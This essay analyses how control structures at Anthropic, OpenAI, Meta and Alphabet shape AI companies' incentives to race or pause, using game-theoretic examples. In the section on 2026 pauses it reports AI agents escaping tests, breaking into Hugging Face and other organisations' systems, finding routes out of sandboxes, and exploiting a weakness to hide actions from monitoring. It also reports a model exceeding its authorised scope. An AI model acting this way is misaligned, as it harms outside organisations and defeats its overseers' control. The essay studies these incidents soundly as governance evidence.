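Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's risk assessments are adequate and what to do next, Sharma writes. Shareholders don't vote on whether to release a model, and the trust usually doesn't either. Before each release, the company's Frontier Red Team looks for abilities that could help cyberattackers. The company can then delay the model, restrict who may use it or keep it from general use. The board's safety and risk committee helps oversee this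 work. When Anthropic first published its prospectus, the committee's members were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

Anthropic's board and the trust must both approve the risk report when the company relies heavily on the argument that its systems add relatively little to the danger other companies' systems already pose. A company that races because its rivals do reasons the same way. The rule therefore gives directors and trustees a veto on racing in the situation where the two-by-two game predicts it.

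The weakness is that management writes the report. A chief executive who concludes that a model is safe enough on its own merits doesn't need the trust's approval, so an honest but optimistic one may never have to ask for it. The policy is also easier to change than a charter, and Anthropic substantially rewrote it in February 2026.

Sharma recommends that companies specify in advance who can impose a pause, who can override it and what must change before work resumes. Anyone who overrides a pause should have to give written reasons before the release. He also wants clear penalties for managers who bypass the rules. Without such penalties, an executive might expect the board to forgive a successful release.

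### Control at OpenAI, Meta, SpaceX and Alphabet

Since its restructuring in October 2025, OpenAI's business has also been a public benefit corporation. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of it but can appoint and replace all of its directors. A safety committee of the foundation's board can stop a release. OpenAI agreed with Delaware's attorney general that directors of the business must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide on safety and security.

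On paper this is a stronger duty than Anthropic's, since it doesn't have to be balanced against other interests. A state attorney general can also enforce it by suing a non-profit that neglects its purpose. But when the restructuring took effect, the foundation and the business had nearly the same board members, so the foundation was hardly an independent check on the business. The safety committee did not stop the release of Astra, despite the testers' doubts. Fried also expects that OpenAI may ask the attorneys general to loosen the agreement if the company's structure makes it hard to list shares at a good price.

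Meta has no trust or foundation above its founder. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes, according to an article on the trading platform Webull. That is close to the combined 61% for Anthropic's seven founders, but Zuckerberg can vote his share alone and elect the whole board. Elon Musk has a similar position at SpaceX, which owns xAI. The Straits Times contrasts SpaceX's recent listing, which concentrated power in Musk, with Anthropic's plan to spread power among its seven founders.

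Alphabet is an ordinary Delaware company, as its *Certificate of Incorporation* (2022) sets out. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold shares with ten votes each and have had just over half of the votes in recent years, though neither is chief executive. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has no comparable power. DeepMind's leaders spent years asking Google for more legal independence, but the talks ended in 2021 without an agreement. So when Hassabis calls for common limits on AI, a rival also has to judge whether Alphabet's chief executive, board and founders would keep to them.

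Anyone who wants restraint against investors' wishes needs different allies at each company. Zuckerberg could order a pause at Meta and survive any shareholder vote, though he would have to justify it as good for the business. Altman would need the support of an OpenAI board that the foundation accepts. Amodei would need the support of most of Anthropic's directors, whom the trust can replace. He could ignore a hostile vote by public shareholders as long as at least three of his co-founders agreed with him.

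### The argument that such structures drift

*Amoral Drift* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected themselves against the wrong people. Hart and Zingales worried about shareholders of listed companies who sell to a bidder with fewer scruples. A private AI company has few such shareholders, but it depends on researchers and suppliers of computing power whom it can't easily replace. Because a start-up is short of cash, it pays them partly in shares. *Amoral Drift* calls them "superstakeholders" because they have a large stake in future profits and can cripple the company by leaving.

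Payment in shares gives employees and suppliers more reason to favour a risky strategy, because they gain a lot if it succeeds. Without shares, an engineer on a fixed salary prefers a stable employer, and a supplier waiting for payment prefers a solvent customer. The chapter's main example is OpenAI in 2023. Its non-profit board had no duty to raise profits, but it gave way when staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. The employees had a lot to lose. A share sale OpenAI completed three months later valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

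Part of this argument is weaker under the arrangements of 2026. In 2023, OpenAI depended so heavily on Microsoft that Altman said losing Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyse the work. Anthropic buys computing power from several suppliers, so no single one has quite as much power over it. Anthropic also has far more cash than a typical start-up and could pay researchers more in salary.

But it still pays them largely in shares, and its new structure also gives employees votes. Suppliers' contracts penalise missed revenue targets whether or not the suppliers can vote. The people who oversee safety may also become shareholders. Financial Express reports a proposed $3 million purchase of Anthropic shares by Liddell, one of the two members of the safety committee.

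*Amoral Drift* suggests paying for scarce resources with unusual kinds of debt instead of shares. A company wouldn't have to repay a "CSR bond" if it met its social goals. With "FLY paper", it would borrow cheaply, but the debt would turn into shares if the founders abandoned the mission. Other shareholders would then own a smaller part of the company, so they have a reason to defend the mission. Anthropic's notes with Broadcom do nearly the opposite, costing Anthropic more when its revenue is lower than expected. *Amoral Drift* acknowledges that few investors would lend on such generous terms. Even fewer would do so for a company that needs hundreds of billions of dollars.

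It is hard to tell whether either company has drifted. Anthropic's huge computing commitments fit the prediction, but its delay of pretraining does not. A company may also have wanted growth from the beginning, in which case pursuing it would not be evidence of drift. *Amoral Drift* asks whether OpenAI's founders were ever really committed to safe development, and finds no easy answer.

### What votes cannot protect

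Founders with enough votes can reply that pressure from outsiders doesn't matter much, because outsiders can't dismiss them. But votes don't oblige anyone to lend to the company, work for it or sell it chips. Suppose that investors in the earlier example have a quarter of the control weight, and that their threats to withhold money lower the leaders' payoff from restraint by one point:

| | No threat | Threat costs leaders one point |
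|---|---|---|
| **Investors have a quarter of the weight** | 56% | 72% |
| **Leaders have full control** | 33% | 50% |

The percentages are trust thresholds, meaning how likely a chief executive must think her rival is to hold back before she will hold back too. Special voting shares can lower the company's threshold from 72% to 50%, a large improvement. But a chief executive who thinks her rival is 40% likely to hold back would still race, although she would have held back if nobody could withhold anything from her.

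The threat is also weaker after a company has raised its money. If a pension fund sells its Anthropic shares, another investor pays for them, and the company loses no cash. With the cash from its listing, Anthropic could tolerate a lower share price for some time. Selling new shares at a low price would not weaken the founders' control, because their votes don't depend on how much of the company they own, according to the prospectus as reported in UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

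The falling price would still hurt the company through its effect on staff. Suppose the company has promised new recruits $2 billion in shares. If the price halves before the company issues them, it must hand out twice as many shares or offer less than its rivals do. Existing employees' savings would also shrink, and some employees would leave.

Voting control is therefore most useful before the company becomes dependent. Founders who can't lose a shareholder vote can turn down an investor who insists on revenue targets, or order less computing power and grow more slowly. Anthropic's founders had great influence well before the listing, yet the company still signed the contracts that now make a delay expensive. The founders may have thought the contracts were necessary for Anthropic to stay near the front, and they may also have wanted the growth.

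### When the founder most wants to race

So far the founders in these examples have been the cautious party. But special voting shares protect whatever the founder wants, and a founder may want to beat competitors.

Companies usually defend these shares as protection from impatient investors, and The Next Web describes the same pattern at Meta and Snap. At Meta, the shares have also protected management from shareholders who wanted more caution. For years, activists tried to raise children's safety at the company's annual meetings, but Meta resisted, and no shareholder proposal could have passed without Zuckerberg's votes. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue, The Straits Times reports. Zuckerberg said in 2025 that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars on AI was a smaller risk than being late to superintelligence.

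A founder can act against investors' interests simply because he cares about being first. The purely financial investor in the earlier example, who thinks racing adds a 30% chance of total loss, had payoffs of T = 84, R = 91, P = 70 and S = 51, so she would keep to a joint pause. Suppose a founder agrees with her about the money and the danger, but also gains 10 points from the glory of being ahead and loses 10 from the humiliation of being left behind. His payoffs are T = 94, R = 91, P = 70 and S = 41, which put him in a prisoner's dilemma, so he would break the pause.

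If this founder has complete control, his company races however much it trusts its rival. The company would keep to a joint pause only if the investor's weight were above 0.3. At equal weights, it would need to be 92% sure that its rival would do the same, compared with 73% if the investor decided alone. In such a company, taking votes away from investors makes the race worse.

Founders may also race because they distrust each other. In 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that if somebody was going to build advanced AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In 2017, their co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told Musk that the structure he wanted for OpenAI could give him absolute control over AGI. Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI, and Musk started xAI. Each new company increased the number of competitors while giving its founders more control over how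 they built the technology.

This belief can be sincere but biased. Suppose twenty equally well-informed people each consider whether starting an AI company would make the world safer. Their estimates will differ by chance, and the few who go ahead will tend to be those who overestimate the benefit. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. It suggests that founders of AI companies are, on average, too confident that their company should lead.

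Anthropic's plans show how such confidence can support racing even in a company that calls for a slowdown. Mowshowitz thinks the core of its business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI systems to build better ones. In his reading of the prospectus, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. A founder who believes this may support a joint pause and still think it irresponsible to fall behind without one.

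Having seven founders instead of one gives Anthropic some protection. If they disagree about how cautious to be, the fourth most cautious has the deciding vote, so one reckless founder can't decide for the company. But the founders left OpenAI together and have stayed united for more than five years, so they may all make the same mistake.

The trust could correct such a mistake, because its trustees hold no shares in the company and did not found it. At present, management needs their approval for a release only when its case for the release relies heavily on the danger from other companies' models. Anthropic could extend that rule to any release that its Responsible Scaling Officer opposes. It could also put the rule in its charter, so that the chief executive and the board could not remove it on their own.

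## What happened when AI companies tried to hold back

A trustee's veto over releases is useful only if the trustee can withstand the reaction to using it. OpenAI's board had full legal power to dismiss its chief executive in November 2023, but it reversed the dismissal within five days. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic did hold back in smaller ways, usually after an accident and for a few weeks at a time.

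### OpenAI in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors on OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no board seat, and it learned of the decision only just before the public did.

By Monday, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, his co-founder Greg Brockman and any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 staff signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. The signers included the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier. Late on Tuesday the board agreed to reinstate Altman, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him stepped down.

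Neither the staff nor Microsoft had a vote. They won because the directors would otherwise have controlled a company with hardly anyone in it.

Many employees had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of staff shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion (or $80 billion in some reports), about three times its valuation earlier in the year. Few people expected the sale to go ahead at that price without Altman. Microsoft also promised to match the pay of any employee who joined it, so staff could carry out their threat to leave at little financial cost.

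But about 91% of the staff signed, including recent recruits with little to sell. Many were loyal to Altman, and some may have been afraid of him. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said people were scared to oppose him. After the first few hundred signatures, refusing to sign was also risky for anyone who expected him to win.

The board's silence probably made all these motives stronger. The employees who signed the letter complained that the directors had never given written evidence for their accusations. If an employee doesn't know why the chief executive has gone and can see her company collapsing, she has good reason to want him back, even if she owns no shares and doesn't much like him. Nobody has published a list of signatories with their shareholdings, so we can't tell how far they were motivated by loyalty and how far by money. But the directors gave the staff no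 reason to accept a financial loss, and it would be surprising if many had accepted one anyway.

The crisis is an imperfect test of whether staff would block restraint, because the board had not proposed any. Emmett Shear, who was interim chief executive for two days, said the directors had not removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety. In March 2024, a review by the law firm WilmerHale concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The episode shows that employees can overturn a decision by the people with legal control, but some of the same employees might have supported the board if it had announced that Altman was about to release a model his own testers thought dangerous.

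### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped this promise in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company promised instead to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and a plan for reducing them. The people best placed to defend the original promise allowed the change, since the old policy required the board to approve such changes in consultation with the trust.

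Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It added that no company could provide some of the strongest safeguards alone, such as protecting a model's weights from a hostile state. Chris Painter, of the non-profit AI evaluator METR, told TIME that without fixed limits the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. A promise to pause is also easy to keep while models are harmless, and Anthropic gave its promise up just as its models were becoming capable enough for it to matter.

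In the two-by-two game, the old promise meant holding back even if the rival raced. A leader in an assurance game would not want to do that, because she prefers the payoff when both race (P) to the payoff from holding back alone (S). The change is therefore what one would expect from a sincere leader who has stopped believing that others will follow, but one would also expect it if investors had gained influence. Anthropic had raised $30 billion that month at a valuation of $380 billion, but no published evidence suggests that its investors asked for the change.

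The new condition also gives a close rival little reassurance. If Anthropic slows down only when it has a clear lead, the rival can end the slowdown by catching up. Anthropic would then race just when the rival most needs to know what Anthropic will do.

A promise to stop if others stop could work better. Lawfare quotes a market-leading AI company as expecting to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Two companies with such a policy could still race indefinitely, each waiting for the other, unless they can discuss timing and let someone check that both have slowed down or paused. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust law may deter even clearly helpful cooperation, such as joint safety tests. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*,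 call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. The companies could probably do more under existing law than they have so far, short of explicitly agreeing on when to stop training.

### What the companies held back in 2026

Despite the weaker promise, 2026 brought more actual restraint than any earlier year.

| What the company held back | Reason | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: general release of Mythos Preview | Its skill at finding flaws in software | From April; stronger models followed in June |
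| OpenAI: parts of its training | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face | Two weeks for some training in August; the largest run waited until 28 August |
| Anthropic: riskier training environments | Its models had broken into three organisations during tests | Several weeks in summer |
| OpenAI: training of its most capable models | A research model had reached the internet | At most 11 days, to 1 October |
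| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | It did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | OpenAI cancelled the planned October release |
| Anthropic: its next pretraining run | More time for alignment and security | At least six weeks, to January |

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. The company lost some sales by doing this, but it had more customers than it could serve, so it could use the same chips to sell access to other models. The publicity about a model too capable to release probably didn't hurt its reputation with investors either.

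In *巨头喊减速，华尔街急了，谁捡漏？*, an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, 董 (2026) reports that Anthropic published a warning in June about AI systems that improve themselves and called on the leading developers to slow down or even pause. Five days later, it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. 董 describes the leaders' later agreement on pacing as a statement that was easy to make and meant to manage expectations.

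That month the US government also imposed restraint on Anthropic by taking its best models off the market for twenty days, and then restricted OpenAI's too, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026), a personal newsletter. Anthropic's investors could not prevent this and apparently didn't hold it against the company for long, since its valuation was about $300 billion higher at the November listing than in its last private funding round.

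OpenAI's pauses followed accidents. In July its agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, and in September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says the company then moved training into offline environments and had its strongest models attack the barriers. The models found ways out of supposedly hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet, and ways for agents on separate tasks to communicate. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

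Three weeks later METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), they had found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, so the company had decided for itself when it was safe to continue.

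A company that cared only about profit would probably have paused too. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and some of them could sue. If it had kept training in an environment it knew was insecure, the next break-in would have been much harder to defend in court. The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's pause after its models entered three organisations' systems. These decisions are evidence that the companies respond to accidents, but not that they would give up much to prevent one.

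The pauses were also fairly cheap. At a 10% discount rate, delaying all future profits by 11 days would reduce the value of a $1.25 trillion company by about $3.6 billion, or 0.3%. The true cost was probably lower, because OpenAI continued to sell its existing models. Despite the August pause, OpenAI still began releasing Astra on 3 September.

Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run is better evidence of voluntary restraint, because no single accident forced it. By the same method, a six-week delay would cost Anthropic's shareholders about $14 billion if it postponed all later profits. But outsiders have only Anthropic's word for the original date. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may also have been costly, but a model that exceeds its instructions is a commercial problem as well as a danger, because a business can't easily use an assistant that might attack a stranger's server.

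The reports on these pauses don't mention any investor or group of employees trying to stop them. An investor would be unlikely to complain publicly about a company fixing its security, and many employees had asked in July for the means to slow down. The pauses were too short to show how either group would react to one lasting six months.

### OpenAI's postponed listing

On 12 September Altman ruled out listing OpenAI on a stock exchange in 2026. He called it an "ill-advised moment" because of concerns about safety (Ma, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, 2026). He also said that OpenAI did not feel pressure to list (IANS, *Sam Altman backs call for slower AI development*, 2026).

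OpenAI had been moving towards the same date for other reasons. In June, The New York Times reported that the company was considering a delay until 2027, when SpaceX's shares had dropped sharply after a rapid rise (Business Today, *2026 public debut*, 2026). In August, the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told staff that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027, though she left open an earlier listing. Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026) quotes her as saying that the $122 billion raised in March "gives us flexibility". Altman's announcement therefore mostly ruled out an earlier listing that was already unlikely.

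A private company can train and release models as fast as a listed one, so a late listing is not in itself restraint. It could make restraint easier, because OpenAI's managers don't yet have to answer to public shareholders every quarter. OpenAI had said in June that some of the things it wanted to do were probably easier as a private company. But without money from a listing, a company must keep private investors interested, which could make restraint harder. In November OpenAI fell well short of its fundraising target, while Anthropic's listing raised several times as much as OpenAI did. The delay may have cost OpenAI more than Friar expected in August, although a listing by OpenAI would have met the same weak market for AI shares.

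### What the leaders say about the pressure on them

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warns that a race to the bottom, "spurred by commercial incentives", can make the dangers of AI worse. He argues for slowing down now because AI systems have begun to help build their successors, which has sped up progress since the summer, and because he fears that within six to 12 months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the whole internet. A slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, he writes, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones, but an extra year or two studying today's models could greatly reduce the risk.

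His plan commits Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, whether or not other companies do the same. It would limit the rate of progress only in coordination with other companies in democratic countries, with help from governments, and would then attempt an agreement with authoritarian countries. He writes that coordination would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", so he evidently thinks that a company that slowed down alone would lose that advantage.

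But he does not claim that anyone inside Anthropic is stopping him. In November Amodei wrote that the company had often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. He called a pause infeasible and undesirable, for reasons that did not include investors: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that AI can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to think otherwise.

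Some of the reasons would apply even to a chief executive with complete control and no shareholders. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* makes this point about China with a model of a two-player race. In one outcome, called Trust, both sides would like to pause but each fears being the only one to do so. In another, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the side behind sprints to overtake it. The article argues that Amodei assumes Subversion in his essay and tries to solve it by restricting China's access to chips. In the model, Subversion ends when the side behind becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but Amodei includes only a sentence about sharing evidence of accidents with Beijing.

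Altman's statements became stronger over the summer. Inc. Russia reports that he said on a podcast in July that AI development might have to slow down, and that it was hard to find a way to do this that neither shut out smaller competitors nor looked like collusion. In September he told a company meeting that OpenAI was open to slowing down, according to The News International's *Sam Altman says OpenAI open to slower AI development amid safety scrutiny* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), a Bloomberg report, adds that he expected slowing down to have a cost. Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman reveals ‘two ways AI progress could go very badly’* reports that he then wrote that pacing did not mean stopping, and that no amount of competitive pressure on American companies could justify recklessness. Before some of its large training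 runs, OpenAI now prepares a written argument that it is safe to proceed.

A more dramatic remark is harder to rely on. 董, writing in Chinese and without naming an occasion, reports that Altman said he would not hesitate to fight investors if AI development had to pause. The article appeared on 14 September, two days after *Fortune* published parts of its interview with him. That interview is the most likely source, but the link is unconfirmed. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) summarises his view that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves. That is a principle for making decisions, without the Chinese version's promise to fight investors. If he did make that promise, he was also admitting that he expected investors to resist.

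So neither leader blames his own investors or staff for the race, which is some evidence against the idea that these groups control him. But both were raising tens of billions of dollars that autumn, and a chief executive asking investors for money will not tell them that they endanger the world.

### Constrained leaders and unwilling leaders

Two hypothetical companies are racing each other. The first company's chief executive has the leaders' payoffs from the earlier example (R = 10, T = 6, P = 3, S = 1), but investors have a control weight of 0.4, so the company will hold back only if it is at least 78% sure that its rival will too. The second company's chief executive has full control and wants to win, and his payoffs are the same except that T is 12. Each company thinks there is a 60% chance that the other will hold back.

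| | Constrained leader | Leader who wants to win |
|---|---|---|
| Now | Races | Races |
| Offered a law that binds both companies | Supports it | Supports it |
| Investors' weight falls from 0.4 to 0.25 | Holds back | No investors to blame |
| Confidence in the rival rises to 90% | Holds back | Races |

The second leader sincerely supports the law because he prefers joint restraint (10) to a joint race (3), but he would still cheat if he could. Outsiders can't tell the two leaders apart until the pressure on them or their confidence in the rival changes.

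Anthropic's listing partly tests how a company behaves when the pressure on it changes. The listing gave Anthropic more cash and secured the founders' control over general votes, and in the same month the company delayed its next pretraining run by six weeks. This fits a leader who had wanted to slow down and now had more freedom to do so. It fits less well with a leader who only wants to win, though he might also accept a six-week delay if the model needed more work. A longer delay, or one that let a rival take the lead, would be much stronger evidence that the leader had been constrained.

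In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei about commercial incentives and accepts that his concern may be genuine, but observes that Anthropic was winning the race and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. In a newsletter post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he adds that Amodei was very worried, but not enough to delay Anthropic's listing. Karpf has a point about the commitments that come with new shareholders, but a private Anthropic would still have had to raise the money, perhaps on terms that gave investors more control.

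Restraint that investors would hardly notice is also informative. A leader constrained by investors should take every such step, and one who keeps putting these steps off probably doesn't care much about them. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators the same access as an employee. thezvi reports that the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them everything they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, reports that Anthropic is also paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is about 0.3% of Anthropic's current revenue, so it is weak evidence that the company is willing to make sacrifices. Karpf objects that bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, are effective because the government can punish a bank. An evaluator invited by the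 company can only report what it finds.

Lobbying may be more revealing than speeches, because a company usually does it out of sight. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, wrote on X that technology companies have long said one thing and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. Axios reports that he cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat bills in Massachusetts and other states that would have required outside audits. OpenAI can answer that it prefers one federal law to fifty different state laws. If so, it should support a federal bill with audits at least as strict as those it opposed in the states.

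A leader can also make her preferences clearer by saying what she would do if everyone else cooperated. thezvi wants Amodei to answer the blogger Scott Alexander's question of whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country and company joined it. Rivals would then know whether only doubts about others keep him from stopping, or whether he would keep going even under a perfect treaty. Such statements are easy to make, but a leader who commits himself in public will find it more embarrassing to refuse later.

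### Why a leader may ask for outside rules

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained how a person can gain from having fewer choices. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000. Buying the house for $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in total, more than it is worth to him, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

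A chief executive could use a law in much the same way against her investors. In the earlier example, the investors' threat to withhold money doubled the leaders' trust threshold. If a law requires every company to test its models for three more months, investors gain nothing by threatening one company, because its rivals must wait too. She can also truthfully tell them that she has no choice. She may therefore want the government to order something she would never do alone.

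In a 1973 article about ice hockey, Schelling wrote that players knew helmets would protect them, but most didn't wear one because the others didn't. Some said they would gladly wear one if the league required it. People in AI companies apparently feel something similar. In *Being Against Handoverism*, thezvi quotes a remark by the writer Ruxandra Teslo that some of the people building AI want an external force to stop them because they feel they can't stop on their own.

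The political scientist Robert Putnam applied similar reasoning to diplomacy in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). A national leader plays two games at once, because she must bargain with foreign governments and also win the approval of her own parliament, voters and interest groups. Putnam calls the set of agreements she could get approved at home her win-set. An agreement is possible only if the two sides' win-sets overlap.

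Suppose the leaders of two AI companies are negotiating an industry-wide pause. The first leader wants nine months, but her investors and lenders would accept at most four. The second company would accept anything from three to nine months. They can agree on a pause of three to four months, although both leaders might have liked a longer one. If the first company's investors would accept only two months, the companies could not agree, even if their leaders trusted each other completely.

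Outside pressure can enlarge a win-set. Putnam's main example is the 1978 economic summit in Bonn, where West Germany and Japan agreed to stimulate their economies and the United States agreed to let its oil prices rise to world levels. In each country, some officials already wanted the measure but could not get it through at home until foreign demands gave them the argument they needed. A chief executive who favours caution might likewise get a pause past her board if a rival offered to pause in return, or if regulators insisted.

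A small win-set helps a leader in bargaining, though, so she has a reason to exaggerate how small hers is. Suppose the investors in the example would accept eight months but the first chief executive wants only four. She can tell her rival that her investors will never agree to more than four. He accepts the shorter pause she wanted and blames investors who were never consulted. Putnam distinguishes breaking a promise by choice from failing to get it approved at home, which he calls involuntary defection. He warns that the other side may be unable to tell which has happened, and that a leader can exploit this.

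A call for regulation can be an excuse in the same way. The leader gets credit for wanting restraint and continues to race until the government acts. She risks little if she expects it to refuse. That was a reasonable expectation in the United States in September 2026, where Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause" because the Chinese would not. A leader may also want regulation because it would benefit her company. The New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler's argument that an industry often acquires regulation for its own benefit, and The American Conservative thinks that Amodei's proposals would create a cartel, since only rich companies could afford to comply.

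The details of a proposal help distinguish these motives. A company that wanted protection from smaller competitors would ask for expensive paperwork and a limit on its own liability. Amodei instead proposes that states should remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that complying with the federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits. Both would cost Anthropic money if something went wrong. His proposals could still favour large companies by accident, and he has not yet had to choose between keeping these conditions and backing a bill that might pass without them.

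Putnam's theory also suggests a way to test, before any law exists, a chief executive's claim that investors and suppliers limit how long she can pause. A rival or a regulator can ask those people to join the agreement. Google and Broadcom could promise Anthropic not to count a verified pause as a missed revenue target, and Anthropic's founders and trust could approve the conditions in advance. The OpenAI foundation's board and the company's largest investors could do the same. Their refusal would show that the obstacle was real, but if they agreed, the chief executive could no longer blame them if she still didn't pause.
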